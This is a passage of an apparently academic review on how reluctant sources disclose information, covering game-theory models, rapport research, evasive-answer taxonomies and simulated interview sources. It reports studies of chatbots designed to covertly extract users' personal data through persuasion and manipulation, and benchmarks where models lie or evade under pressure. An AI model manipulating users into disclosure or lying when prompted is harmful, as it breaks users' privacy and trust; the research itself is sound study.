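| 2 | 20% to 40% | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 40% to 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 60% to 80% | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | above 80% | 2 | 6 |

If the expert can only talk, the decision-maker never believes him, because in state K he would rather she think the state is L, and in L he would rather she think it is K. She therefore sticks to action 3, and he gets 0. If he has one chance to prove the state, he can do so and get 2 in K or 1 in L. He can get 2 in both states by sometimes staying silent in K and always staying silent in L.

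He gets 3 in both states if he talks first and keeps the proof for later. He begins with a hint that is right three times out of four. If it points to L, her belief in K falls to 25%, she takes action 2 and he gets 3. If it points to K, her belief rises to 75%. She would then take action 4, which would give him 4 or 5 depending on the state, so he would always hint at K if the talk stopped there. So they toss a joint coin. On heads she takes action 4, and on tails he has to prove the state, which gets him 2 or 1 respectively. The average is 3 in either state, the same as he gets from hinting at L, so he has no reason to give a misleading hint. If he refuses to produce the proof after tails, she goes back to action 3 and he gets nothing.

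If he had proved the state at the outset, he would have removed the doubt that makes actions 2 and 4 possible. By holding the proof back, he can leave her partly uncertain and still give her a reason to take his hint seriously. She would prefer immediate proof, which would give her an average payoff of 10, compared with 8.3 in the staged conversation and 7 with no information.

### Selling a secret in pieces

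A source who is selling information has another reason to release it gradually. Buyers can't be sure the information is worth anything until they hear it, and once they have heard it they won't pay. *Selling Information* (Johannes Hörner and Andrzej Skrzypacz, 2016) shows that gradual release eases this problem.

Suppose a man offers a newspaper what he says are a plant's alarm records. The paper gains 1 by publishing them if they are genuine and loses 1 if they are forged, and the editor thinks each is equally likely. A test that showed which they were would be worth ½ to her, since half the time it would let her publish and gain 1. She pays ½ in advance, and a seller with genuine records earns ½.

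The seller can earn more by splitting the test into two parts. The first might be a page that the buyer can compare with the fire brigade's log. Genuine records always pass this part, and forgeries pass it a third of the time. A pass raises her confidence to ¾, at which publishing is worth ½ to her. She expects a pass two thirds of the time, so she will pay ⅓ for this part. The second part settles the question and raises the expected value of her decision from ½ to ¾, so she will pay another ¼. A seller with genuine records collects 7/12, about 0.58, instead of the 0.5 he would get for the whole test at once. As he splits the test into more and smaller parts, his total approaches 0.69.

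The editor's expected payment is still ½. The forger loses what the genuine seller gains, because he often fails the first test and never receives the second payment. If the editor had started out more doubtful, the seller would have had to give the first page away, since a page that only brings her up to even odds is worth nothing to her. Hörner and Skrzypacz find the same pattern, in which the seller gives away some information at the start and sells the rest in small instalments. A questioner who offers something other than money, such as favourable coverage or leniency, could face this pattern too, and a source who volunteers information early may be planning to trade the rest.

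### Hints that a speaker can deny

In all these models the listener knows how vague the speaker is being, and the speaker never needs to pretend he meant something else. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (Tang and Ogaku, 2025) explains indirect speech this way, as a coarser set of Crawford and Sobel's intervals. In its model, a witness usually adds to the speaker's bias. With one witness, a bias of 0.08 becomes about 0.086, and the maximum number of intervals falls from three to two.

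Steven Pinker, Martin Nowak and James Lee, in *The Logic of Indirect Speech* (2008), offer a different reason for vagueness. A driver stopped for speeding doesn't know whether the officer takes bribes. Suppose a ticket costs 100, a bribe 50 and an arrest for bribery 1,000, and one officer in ten is corrupt. Saying nothing costs the driver 100. An open offer costs him 50 with a corrupt officer and 1,000 with an honest one, or 905 on average. If he remarks that it might be simplest to settle the matter here, a corrupt officer takes the hint, while an honest one can't prove anything and writes the ticket. The average cost is then 95. Vagueness helps the speaker because it lets a cooperative listener act on the remark without giving a hostile one proof.

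The main objection is that if only people offering bribes talk about settling the matter here, an honest officer understands the remark as well as a corrupt one does, and it isn't clear what the driver could still deny. The theory can survive this if a corrupt officer needs less certainty to act than an honest one does. Suppose a corrupt officer acts when he is 60% sure that he has heard an offer, and a court convicts at 95%. The hint then works as long as between 5% and 40% of the drivers who use it aren't offering a bribe. These innocent drivers provide cover for the others, just as managers who really hadn't heard about the inspection did for one who had. Once a phrase becomes a well-known code, innocent people avoid it and the cover disappears.

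That answer doesn't cover cases with no court and no penalty, such as a man's sexual invitation to a woman when both understand it. Here Pinker, Nowak and Lee appeal to common knowledge, in which each person knows something, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. An open proposal creates it. After a hint, she may be sure what he meant and he may be sure that she turned him down, but neither can be certain that the other is certain, so they can go on as friends. This seems plausible, but it changes the theory a good deal, since the speaker is no longer hiding his meaning from the listener. The version with penalties fits the plant manager better. If he tells the reporter, "I'd ask who had the night shift," she knows where to look, and he can still tell his employer that he never mentioned the alarm.

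## Studies of people: does rapport make them tell more?

In the models so far, the manager tells the reporter more only if he benefits from doing so. Reporters, detectives and therapists tend to believe that people also tell more to someone they like and trust, and designers of simulated sources have built this belief into their software. Research on people gives it some support, but the effects are small where researchers have measured them turn by turn, and much of the evidence comes from people who had nothing to hide.

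### Witnesses and suspects

*Eliciting human intelligence*, a study of police officers who handle informants, reports that they see rapport as fundamental to getting information and often liken it to friendship. Rapport also has a key role in PEACE, the interviewing model that police in England and Wales use. The officers' experience is some evidence that rapport works, but an officer who befriends an informant never learns what the informant would have told a less friendly colleague.

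Experiments can test whether rapport makes people tell more, but reviewers have had trouble combining the results. *Exploring the Use of Rapport in Professional Information-Gathering* (Gabbert and colleagues, 2020) maps 35 studies by how they built rapport, how they measured it and what kind of disclosure they examined, but it doesn't combine their results into one effect. *Meta-analysis of the effects of two interviewing practices on children's disclosures* (Lavoie, Wyman and colleagues) pools results for children in forensic interviews, but only nine of its 35 studies dealt with rapport. *Using Rapport Building to Improve Information Yield When Interviewing Adolescents* (2024), a review, reports that there is very little research on how best to question adolescents.

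There seems to be no pooled estimate of rapport's effect on adults. The closest is *The cognitive interview*, a 1999 meta-analysis of a package of techniques that help witnesses remember, only one of which is building rapport. It combined 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees. Witnesses in cognitive interviews reported more correct details than witnesses in control interviews, with an effect size (d) of 0.87. If scores follow a bell curve, the average witness in a cognitive interview gave more correct details than about 81% of the control group. Witnesses in cognitive interviews also gave more wrong details (d = 0.28), so their accuracy was similar, at 85% against 82%. Rapport alone presumably adds less than the whole package.

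Wrong details may increase because witnesses become willing to mention things they are less sure of. Horry and colleagues (2020) suggest this explanation for the Self-Administered Interview, a written version of the cognitive interview that also tends to increase both correct and incorrect details. Suppose a night-shift worker at the plant is certain of six details about the accident, all correct, and has hazy memories of four more, two of them correct. He tells a brusque interviewer only the six, but tells a friendly one all ten. The friendly interviewer gets eight correct details and two wrong ones, although the worker remembers the same amount in both interviews.

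Experiments that vary only rapport have had mixed results. Some find that witnesses give more correct details, without more errors, when the interviewer is friendly, and others find no difference in what witnesses report. Cooke and Wheatcroft (2026), in *Enhancing police interviews*, randomly assigned 198 adults to a control condition, a rapport condition or a verbal instruction condition. Their clearest results were for the instruction. Participants aged 18 to 33 who received it were less accurate in free recall and more prone to confabulation (filling gaps in memory with invented details).

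The bigger problem for simulating the plant manager is that mock witnesses have nothing to lose. After watching a video of a staged crime, they want to help and struggle only to remember, while the manager remembers the inspector's warning clearly. *Culture of Silence* comes closer to his situation. It found that mock witnesses disclosed less when they had a relationship with the perpetrator. It also replicated earlier findings that people from collectivistic cultures, where speakers leave much to context, may volunteer less than they know.

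Researchers also complain so often about conflicting definitions of rapport that Neequaye and Mac Giolla (2022) studied the definitions in *The Use of the Term Rapport in the Investigative Interviewing Literature*. Measures of rapport can be circular too. Weiher, Beukers and Watson, in *The link between suspect verbosity during investigative interviews and observer‐rapport*, warn that interviewers learn to associate rapport with detailed answers, and so may judge it by how much the suspect says. A suspect who talks for an hour without saying anything useful would then seem to have good rapport with the interviewer. A scale for language models in *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling* (2024) has the same problem. It gives a session 4 out of 5 for mutual trust if, among other things, the client is willing to disclose some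 personal concerns, so scores will correlate with disclosure whether or not trust causes it.

In *I helped the interviewer and I liked it*, 109 people watched a mock crime and then had an interview with or without rapport. Those who had experienced rapport reported more benevolence, and more of them volunteered to help the investigator afterwards. This suggests that rapport can change what a source wants, so a model of the manager might have to include some concern for how the reporter fares. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, points out that most studies looked at rapport in person, where an interviewer can also use facial expressions and posture. These are not available in a text-based simulator.

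### Therapy, turn by turn

Therapy is a better test of reluctance, because clients have things they would rather not talk about. Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, analysed about 2,000 hours of one-to-one therapy, covering 1,610 sessions with 37 clients, from Alexander Street, a library archive of anonymised transcripts. They dropped each client's first session because there was no earlier session to take a rapport score from, which left 1,573 sessions and 119,233 client turns.

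A language model, GPT-4o-mini, did most of the scoring. It rated each client turn as general disclosure (impersonal talk), medium (such as mentioning a new job) or high (revealing something intimate). It rated each therapist turn for empathy and for exploration, which means asking about the client's feelings and experiences. It also scored rapport on a 7-point scale for liking, confidence, appreciation and trust. Each turn's scores are averages from three separate runs.

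Chen and colleagues checked the scores by having trained students rate samples of the same material. Agreement between the model and the students (an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect) was 0.78 for disclosure, 0.81 for rapport and between 0.60 and 0.75 for the therapist's behaviour. The students had studied some psychology but were not clinicians.

The researchers then fitted a structural equation model, a set of regression equations estimated together. One equation predicted how much the client disclosed in a turn, and four predicted the emotions she expressed. All five used the same predictors: the therapist's empathy and exploration in the previous turn, rapport in the previous session, and the number of sessions so far. Estimating the equations together allows for a client being both unusually open and unusually sad in the same turn. The model has enough free parameters to fit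 any data perfectly, so its fit is not evidence that it is correct.

| Predictor | Association with disclosure in the client's next turn | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist's empathy | 0.086 | 0.078 to 0.095 |
| Therapist's exploration | 0.086 | 0.078 to 0.094 |
| Rapport in the previous session | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Number of sessions so far (logarithm) | 0.008 | −0.009 to 0.025 |

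The coefficients are standardised, so after a therapist turn that was one standard deviation more empathic, the client disclosed 0.086 standard deviations more. If disclosure were yes-or-no and clients disclosed in half of their turns, this would raise the share to about 54%. A question that invited the client to say more was associated with an increase of the same size. Empathy was also associated with more sadness, anxiety, fear and depression in the client's reply (0.118), which fits the idea that the client was approaching something painful.

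Rapport from the previous session made no detectable difference to disclosure, and the narrow interval is consistent with only a tiny effect, if any. But the relationship could still matter. Chen and colleagues standardised every measure within each client, which removes all differences between clients. They could therefore test whether a client opens up more after a session with better rapport than she usually has, but not whether clients who get on well with their therapists tell them more than clients who don't. In addition, GPT-4o-mini judged rapport as an outside observer. Chen and colleagues note that observers and clients often see the relationship differently, and that the client's own view better predicts the success of treatment.

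The positive results have other possible explanations. Suppose a client says her father died in March. The therapist replies, "That must have been very hard," and the client goes on to describe the funeral. The therapist was empathic because the client had begun to tell a painful story, and the client may have continued for the same reason. She might have done so even if the therapist had only nodded. The statistical model doesn't include the client's previous turn, so it can't separate these explanations. GPT-4o-mini also scored both speakers, and if it tends to rate emotional passages as both empathic and revealing, that alone would create an association. The order of the turns rules out one alternative, because the client's reply can't have caused what the therapist said before it. Randomly varying the therapist's replies would test whether empathy increases disclosure, but this is hard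 to justify with real clients.

### Trust during a session

A single score for a whole session can hide changes within it. In *Trust Modeling in Counseling Conversations*, Srivastava, Shaik and colleagues (2025) rated patients' trust turn by turn in 212 counselling sessions to build the MENTAL-TRUST dataset. At level 1 patients refuse to open up, at 2 they hesitate, at 3 they engage but need prompting or wander off the subject, and at 4 they talk fully about their main problem. Half-steps bring the total to seven levels. Every session starts at 2.5 because the annotators have no evidence yet.

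The half-steps were added after a first attempt with only four levels failed. The annotators' agreement in that attempt was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Half-steps raised it to 0.43, and clearer rules about what counted as going off topic raised it to 0.77.

Srivastava and colleagues report changes in trust for 167 of the sessions. Trust rose 342 times, by half a level on average, and fell 162 times, by slightly more than a full level on average. The rises total about 172 levels and the falls about 169, so the average session ended with trust almost exactly where it began. Between changes, trust stayed the same for eight or nine turns on average. Nearly every rise was half a level, the smallest change the scale allows, so trust may grow more gradually than the scale can record.

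Srivastava and colleagues define trust as willingness to disclose, and their annotators judged it from what patients disclosed. MENTAL-TRUST therefore records how openness rises and falls during a session, and it can't show that feeling safe makes people more open. It doesn't establish what causes the falls either. Srivastava and colleagues link them to digressions, but digressing is one of their criteria for a lower score.

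*PatientAct* (2026), a simulated therapy client, bases its trust score on this work, and the score determines what the client may disclose next. Each change raises or lowers the score by 0.25 or 0.5. The largest possible fall is half the average fall in MENTAL-TRUST. It is also no bigger than the largest possible rise, so falls can outweigh rises only if the software applies the larger step more often when the therapist does badly.

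A designer who lets a language model keep the trust score should also check the score against human ratings. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, without training on the dataset, matched the annotators' rating in about 23% of turns, though newer models may do better. A much smaller model that Srivastava and colleagues trained on the dataset matched it in 89%.

### Chatbots that ask for personal information

Researchers can assign people to questioners at random when the questioner is a chatbot. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each of 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined four approaches with three language models. Participants believed the study was about the experience of using a chatbot, and learned its full purpose afterwards. A program counted the personal details in each conversation,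 using 103 categories.

| Chatbot's approach | Personal details obtained | People confirmed to have given false details |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | Fewest, usually close to none | 3 |
| Asks directly | Most | 16 |
| Helps first, then asks | About as many as asking directly | 17 |
| Helps, shows empathy and asks | Fewer than the other two that ask, more than the plain assistant | 4 |

The last column comes from a random sample of 70 people who said that they had given false information. Zhan and colleagues could check 41 of them against their profiles on the recruitment platform, and 40 of those had given false information.

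The plain assistant rarely asked for personal details, so comparing it with the others mostly shows that people give them when asked. People also disclosed more readily in conversation than on a form. Over 90% of those who talked to a chatbot that asked gave some personal information, compared with only 24% of those who received a form offering a more personalised chat in return.

A better test of what rapport adds is to compare the empathic chatbot with the one that helped first and then asked, because their instructions differed mainly in empathy and support, and they asked roughly equally often. The empathic one obtained fewer details, but people rated it as less of a privacy risk and trusted it as much as the plain assistant. People expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the help-first one, and nobody complained of it after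 talking to the empathic one.

The count of details includes false ones. Without them, the pushier chatbots' lead would shrink and might even disappear, but there is no way to tell because Zhan and colleagues could check only a few facts, such as age, gender and country. The most common details were also fairly harmless (age, hobbies and country), and a person may guard a serious secret quite differently.

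Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found much larger differences in *Power of Words*. In nine sessions each, 84 people talked to chatbots that all tried to draw out private information without being noticed. Some of the chatbots also followed a persuasive strategy. These strategies roughly tripled disclosure of the specific information the chatbot sought and raised overall disclosure by 61%. A version that adapted its strategy to each person obtained the information it sought 73% of the time. Participants didn't notice the manipulation and rated the chatbots that used it as more empathetic and trustworthy.

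Some of these strategies misled people, so their effect is not due to rapport alone. Each person also talked to several chatbots, and an early conversation may have affected how much they told a later chatbot. Zhan and colleagues avoided this by giving each person only one chatbot. Still, both studies suggest that people mind personal questions less when the questions seem relevant. Participants in the Zhang study often thought the chatbot needed the information to give good advice, and those in the Zhan study found the empathic chatbot's questions more relevant than those of the two pushier ones. The reporter might therefore get further with the manager by explaining why she needs to know about the alarm than by telling him she understands how he feels.

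### What a simulator would have to reproduce

A simulated manager who behaved like these people would disclose information mostly in reply to questions, and sympathy in the reporter's last turn would make him slightly more open. Most turns would not change his trust in the reporter, and a tactless remark would lower it more than a considerate one had raised it. If two kind sentences take him from silence to a full confession, reporters who practise on him will expect too much from kindness.

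The manager would also lie when the reporter pressed him. A disclosure gate that releases only true facts omits these lies, so it misses much of the difference between a pushy questioner and an empathic one. In such a simulator, a reporter who fires off questions could collect the most information items without ever getting a false answer. A designer who lets the manager fabricate should count true and false items separately.

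Simulated sources should also differ from one another. One manager might volunteer little to anybody, and another might protect a supervisor who is his friend. A reporter who has practised on only one kind of source may mistake that source's habits for the effect of her technique.

Designers can test some of this with the methods that Chen and colleagues used on therapy transcripts, and at least one virtual patient already builds on their model. They could score a simulator's conversations turn by turn and estimate the same equations. If the estimated effect of empathy in the preceding turn were 0.5 instead of about 0.09, the simulated source would be far easier to win over than the clients in those transcripts. A result near 0.09 would be encouraging for a simulated therapy client. It would be weaker evidence about the plant manager, because therapy clients have come to talk, while he has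 agreed to an interview he would probably prefer to avoid.

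## Studies of evasive answers

Suppose a reporter asks a manager who would rather not be interviewed, "Was the alarm working that night?" The manager knows that a supervisor had switched it off. The table shows seven replies he might give, each with the label that seems to fit best from the scheme in *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026). *SemEval-2026 Task 6* classifies replies in interviews with US presidents into nine types, grouped into three levels of clarity.

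| Kind of reply | The manager's words | Type | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "No. A supervisor had switched it off." | Explicit | Clear reply |
| Lie | "Yes, it was working." | Explicit | Clear reply |
| Refusal | "I'm not going to talk about the alarm." | Declining to answer | Clear non-reply |
| Claimed ignorance | "I don't know." | Claims ignorance | Clear non-reply |
| Vague answer | "We had some issues with our systems." | General | Ambivalent |
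| Hint | "It was awfully quiet in there." | Implicit | Ambivalent |
| Change of subject | "The fire brigade got here in nine minutes." | Dodging | Ambivalent |

The other types are partial answers, requests for clarification, and deflection, in which the speaker starts on the topic and then makes a different point.

The vague answer and the change of subject are evasive because they take the place of an answer, which the refusal does not. Vagueness is harder to judge, since a manager who had heard only that "some systems" failed could honestly say the same thing. The scheme does not consider whether a reply is true. It therefore counts the lie as a clear reply, because the lie answers the question, and "I don't know" as an open non-reply, even though this manager does know.

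In *Answers and evasions*, Clayman (2001) found that people who openly resist a question in a broadcast interview try to limit the damage, while those who resist covertly try to make their resistance less noticeable. The manager might limit the damage by blaming his lawyers, or make his resistance less noticeable by beginning his reply with the word "alarm" and then talking about the fire brigade.

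### Why people equivocate

The best-known explanation of evasive answers comes from *Equivocal Communication* (1990), in which Janet Bavelas and colleagues argue that people equivocate when every direct answer would have bad consequences. They call this an avoidance-avoidance conflict. For example, if a friend asks what you thought of her dreadful singing, you can't answer directly without hurting her or lying, so you say, "You must have practised so much." Because the theory attributes equivocation to the situation, it predicts that honest people will equivocate too.

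About 20 experiments, mostly with imagined situations, tested the theory that people equivocate when every direct answer has a drawback. Some participants had to choose between lying and hurting a friend's feelings, and others between lying for money and telling the truth to their own disadvantage. They replied in writing, by telephone or face to face, and in every experiment the conflict produced equivocal replies. Tanaka and Bell (1996) gave students in the United States and Japan two written scenarios, with or without a conflict, and asked what they would say to someone of equal or higher status. The results strongly supported the theory in both countries. But these students were only imagining the situation, and a person with a job to lose may behave differently.

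The theory makes more precise predictions when the penalties have numbers. Suppose the manager's penalty is 10 for admitting the truth about the alarm, 40 for getting caught in a lie, and 3 for looking shifty. If there is an even chance that the reporter can get the alarm records, the average penalty for lying is 20, so he should evade. If the chance of getting caught is below 7.5%, lying has a lower average penalty than evading, so he should lie. If the alarm had been on, the truth would carry no penalty and he would tell it.

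A manager who evades even though nobody can ever get the records is a hard case for the theory. He may evade because lying troubles his conscience, which is often true, but if his evasion is the only evidence of that, the theory could fit any behaviour. The theory can be tested only if researchers set or measure the costs separately from the behaviour, as Bavelas and colleagues did by writing some situations with a conflict and some without.

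Rehearsed politicians are an even harder case for the theory. Rogers and Norton, in *The Artful Dodger*, describe one whose consultants have told him to talk about health care whatever the moderator asks. Even if he has a safe answer to a question about illegal drugs, he evades it because he would rather talk about health care. One could count the lost airtime as a drawback of answering, but then every direct answer to every question has a drawback. It seems better to accept that the theory explains only evasion under pressure. That counts against the strong version of the theory, which holds that a conflict between undesirable answers is the only consistent cause of evasion. Bello (2006) investigated this version in *Causes and paralinguistic correlates of interpersonal equivocation*.

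### When listeners miss a dodge

Rogers and Norton tested whether listeners notice when a politician answers a different question from the one asked. In their first experiment, 333 people watched a four-minute clip of a mock debate. One speaker gave the same answer about universal health care in every version, but the moderator asked him about either health care or illegal drug use. Viewers then tried to pick the question he had been asked from a list of four. When he had answered the question, 85% chose correctly, compared with 45% when he had dodged it. After the dodge, 40% believed that the moderator had asked about health care. The answer was not ambiguous, as 94% of a separate group who read it on its own matched it to health care.

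After a dodge, viewers' memory of the question depended heavily on what they were paying attention to. Of those told to watch whether the speakers answered, 69% remembered it, compared with 39% of those given no special instructions. Of those told to think about whether they liked the speakers, 25% remembered it, though the gap between 25% and 39% could be chance. A reporter working hard to build rapport might also be paying attention to the wrong thing, but none of the participants in these experiments was conducting an interview.

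In a second experiment, with 243 people and an audio recording, Rogers and Norton added a question about the War on Terror. It was so far from health care that 70% remembered it, compared with 54% for the drugs question. Listeners also rated the speaker lower when he dodged it, giving him 2.75 on a 6-point scale covering trust, liking, honesty and ability, compared with 3.28 when he dodged the drugs question and 3.46 when he answered the question he was asked. In a third experiment, a smooth dodge scored 3.24 and a direct answer full of pauses and "um"s scored 2.78. So if the manager stumbles while admitting to the inspector's warning, he may make a worse impression than if he talked fluently about a related subject.

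When the question stayed on the screen during the answer, 88% of viewers remembered it after a dodge, compared with 39% of viewers who saw no text. Rogers and Norton expect that a vague caption such as "the economy" would help viewers less and might even help the dodger.

The size of the effect is uncertain, since the share of viewers who remembered the drugs question without help ranged from 39% to 67% across the experiments. The viewers were also only watching, while a reporter chooses the question herself and can ask it again. A language model that reads a transcript is more like the viewers who saw the caption, because the question stays in its context. It should be less likely to forget what the reporter asked, but it may still not check whether the manager answered.

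### Replying with a question

The manager could also reply, "Who told you there was a problem with the alarm?" Brad Bitterly and Maurice Schweitzer call this deflection, though the term has a different meaning in the presidential scheme. Their paper *The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions* (2020) compares deflection with other replies in eight experiments.

Bitterly's university, HKUST (2022), describes one design in which participants played art dealers selling a painting. They knew they could charge more if the buyer already owned other pieces from the collection. When asked about this, the buyer gave one of four replies scripted by the researchers.

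| Buyer's reply | Price the buyer paid | What sellers thought of the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | Highest | Liked and trusted |
| Refusal | Lower | Liked and trusted less |
| Lie that the seller later discovered | Lower than after deflection | Trusted much less |
| "How much do you want for this piece?" | Lower than after honesty | Liked and trusted more than after a refusal |

Bitterly and Schweitzer attribute the result to the motives listeners infer. Someone who refuses to answer seems to be hiding something, while someone who responds with a question seems curious. In terms of the disclosure models, a buyer who asks the price to hide his collection is hard to distinguish from buyers who just want to know the price. Deflection sometimes worked better than honesty, for instance when the question was about a person's past untrustworthy behaviour.

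Asking again should remove most of this advantage, but Bitterly told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, that most counterparts never returned to their original question, even when they had a financial incentive to. This helps a source who deflects once, but it may not help the manager much, because journalists have more practice at repeating a question than people recruited to sell an imaginary painting.

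### How the wording of a question matters

A questioner can also choose words that make evasion harder. Schweitzer and Rachel Croson reported in 1999 that direct questions reduced lies of omission in negotiations but could increase outright lies. This fits the equivocation theory. A seller can leave out a fault if nobody asks about it, but once a buyer asks, he has to admit it, lie or find some other reply, and some sellers lie. The questioner is better off with a lie than an omission if she can check it. If she can't, she may be worse off than if the seller had said nothing.

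Julia Minson and colleagues (2018) compared three kinds of wording. For the manager, they would be:

- "What can you tell me about the valve?"
- "The valve was in good order, wasn't it?"
- "What problems did you have with the valve?"

In studies by Minson and colleagues, people disclosed more undesirable information when questions presumed a problem, including in face-to-face job interviews. The researchers attribute this partly to such questions making the questioner seem more assertive and better informed. A source who thinks the questioner already knows about the problem has less to gain by hiding it. These questions could also lead a source who wants to please the questioner to invent a problem, so they are better suited to a source who is hiding something than to one who is unsure.

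### Labelled interviews

Experiments have shown that listeners miss some evasions, and researchers have also annotated interviews to measure how often speakers evade. Thomas and colleagues cite earlier research in which politicians gave explicit replies to 39% to 46% of questions in televised interviews, compared with 70% to 89% for people who weren't politicians.

The presidential dataset, which Thomas and colleagues first released in 2024, covers 287 interviews with George W. Bush, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden between 2006 and 2023. Interviewers often ask several things at once, so the researchers had ChatGPT split each exchange into single questions with the matching parts of the answer, producing 3,445 pairs. Three trained annotators, supervised by an expert in political science, checked the splits against the full text and labelled about 1,150 pairs each. The researchers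 also planted 31 doctored pairs that pointed to a wrong label, and used them to confirm that the annotators were reading the original interviews.

All three annotators labelled the same 317 pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.64 for the three clarity levels and 0.48 for the nine types. They almost never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply (0.97). They disagreed about the middle category, especially the types within it. For example, agreement on whether a reply was "general" or "implicit" was 0.43. These two are hard to tell apart because whether "It was awfully quiet in there" is a hint or a vague remark depends on how much the listener is willing to infer.

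*Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that 59% of the training pairs are labelled ambivalent, 31% clear replies and 10% clear non-replies. A program that called everything ambivalent would be right 59% of the time. The competition built on the dataset avoids rewarding this by using macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each category. A category's F1 combines the share of the program's labels for that category that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. A program that called everything ambivalent would have a macro-F1 of about 0.25.

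The competition was part of SemEval, a series of shared tests for language-processing systems. Teams labelled 237 new pairs from 43 interviews, and the best system scored 0.89 on clarity and 0.68 on the nine types. The runner-up on the types scored 0.61, and the median was about 0.52. The top five systems on clarity all prompted large language models, while smaller models trained on the dataset did clearly worse. The winner predicted the type first, then looked up its clarity level.

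These scores are somewhat inflated because two annotators labelled each pair and a system got credit for matching either one. Still, they suggest that a researcher could use a good language model to count how often a source agent replies clearly, openly declines or does something in between, but that the model would be much less reliable at telling one kind of evasion from another. The Duluth system's most common error was confusing clear replies with ambivalent ones, a distinction that people also disagree about and that a reporter most needs help with.

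Some mistakes come from missing knowledge. If an interviewer asks whether the Federal Reserve made the right move and the president replies that Bernanke is doing a great job, the reply looks like a change of subject to anyone who doesn't know that Ben Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve. Models in the 2024 experiments did better on question-answer pairs without names, and also when the interviewer had asked only one thing. According to *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), the dataset's creators attribute the difficulty with names to common assumptions about them that replies leave unstated. A judge of a simulated plant manager would need similar background knowledge, such as who was on the night shift.

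Presidents are an unusual sample, and the way they answer questions may not carry over to a plant manager or a language model. *PolERo* (2026) applies the same scheme to 3,574 items of Romanian political speech, so the results can be compared across languages and political systems, but only for politicians.

### Evasions by models

Language models also evade questions, and some honesty tests count this separately from lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) pressures a model to make a false statement, then asks it about the same claim three times without pressure to find out what it believes. A second model judges whether each reply commits to the claim being true or false, and a program compares the commitments. The model has lied if its reply under pressure contradicts its belief, and has been honest if the two agree. All other cases go into a third category, which covers evasions, refusals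 and models with no clear belief.

The judge applies a strict standard for commitment, under which "all scientific evidence indicates" counts as a definite claim but "some people say" does not. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the more than 1,500 test cases, which fall into six kinds. In the kind closest to a source agent, the system prompt gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story. These cases need no belief questions because the facts are already in the model's context.

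For the claim "the alarm was on", a model playing the manager lies if it says "yes" and is honest if it says "no". A refusal, a vague remark or a sentence about the fire brigade would presumably fall in the third category, as would a false "I don't know". The category mixes open refusals, which show the reporter that the model is withholding an answer, with replies that might mislead her. It also includes cases where the model had no settled belief to hide, so its share is not simply the rate of evasion.

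Separating truthful from evasive answers still matters for comparing models. If two models each lie in 30% of cases, but one tells the truth in 60% and the other in 10%, a ranking by lies alone would put them level. A reporter would get the truth six times as often from the first, while a designer who wants a source that keeps secrets without lying would prefer the second, which evades more. Models often become evasive under this kind of pressure, so a low lying rate alone is weak evidence of candour.

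A judge that checks only whether an answer commits the speaker will also miss paltering, the psychologists' term for misleading people with true statements. If the manager truthfully says, "We test every alarm on the site once a month," he has not committed himself on whether the alarm was on that night.

### Reading motives from labels

These labels can't show why a speaker evaded. *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) lists several pressures on people who answer questions, including having to choose between equally unwelcome positions, being committed to a conclusion they didn't foresee, and having to reveal something private. A president might also not know the answer, or might not be free to discuss it. Thomas and colleagues warn against treating their labels as judgments of honesty or intent. An earlier dataset of political answers asked annotators whether the speaker's intent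 was honest or deceptive, but the presidential scheme leaves this out because annotators disagree so much about it.

A language model may also evade a question because its system prompt forbids the subject, because its training has made it cautious about accidents and blame, or because it has inferred that a direct answer would hurt the character it plays. The transcript could be the same in all three cases.

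Researchers can narrow down why a simulated manager evades a question by varying the consequences of his answers, as the equivocation experiments did. They could ask him the same question about the alarm in three versions of the story: the alarm was on, the supervisor had switched it off and the records are public, or the supervisor had switched it off and the records are gone. If the manager evades equally often in every version, he is probably following a rule or a habit. If he answers plainly when the alarm was on, evades when the records are public and lies when they are gone, he is responding to the consequences as the theory of Bavelas and colleagues predicts.

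## Simulated news sources that open up when persuaded

In NewsInterview, a game that Spangher and colleagues released in November 2024, one language model plays a reporter and another plays a source. The reporter has a limited number of questions and scores a point for each new information item the source reveals. How much the source reveals depends on how persuaded the source is and on a random draw. A manager who evades only when the records are public is weighing the consequences of each answer, but this source has no job to lose and no records to worry about.

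Spangher and colleagues wanted a game in which the reward arrives late. A considerate remark brings the reporter no immediate reward, but it may bring one several questions later if the source relaxes. They only tested four existing models as players, and hoped that others would train models on the game. They published the work at a conference in July 2025, but all the models date from 2024, and current ones would probably score differently.

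### Where the facts come from

Spangher and colleagues started with 487,310 transcripts, mostly from the US broadcasters NPR and CNN. They removed panel discussions, game shows and duplicates, which left 45,848 one-to-one interviews. Guests speak about twice as much as hosts, with 552 words per interview against 271.

To turn an interview into a game, Llama-3.1-70B condensed the guest's answers into a list of facts and the host's questions into a short list of objectives. An interview with Bill Dudley, a former president of the New York Federal Reserve, produced six facts, including that the economy was adding 150,000 to 200,000 jobs a month and that the stock market would probably have a harder time in 2019. The source model receives the facts, and the player receives only the objectives, which are as brief as "Foreign policy shifts".

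Every fact in the game is therefore something a real guest chose to say on air. The simulated source is reluctant to reveal facts that nobody was hiding, and the game has no counterpart to the inspector's warning, because a transcript can't contain what the guest kept back. Spangher and colleagues suggest giving more points for important items, judged by how long they were discussed in the interview. That would help a reporter who wants the main story, but it would not distinguish dangerous facts from harmless ones.

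### One turn of the game

After each question, the source's side of the game goes through four steps:

1. A language model reads the source's facts and picks the ones that answer the question, leaving out any it has already revealed.
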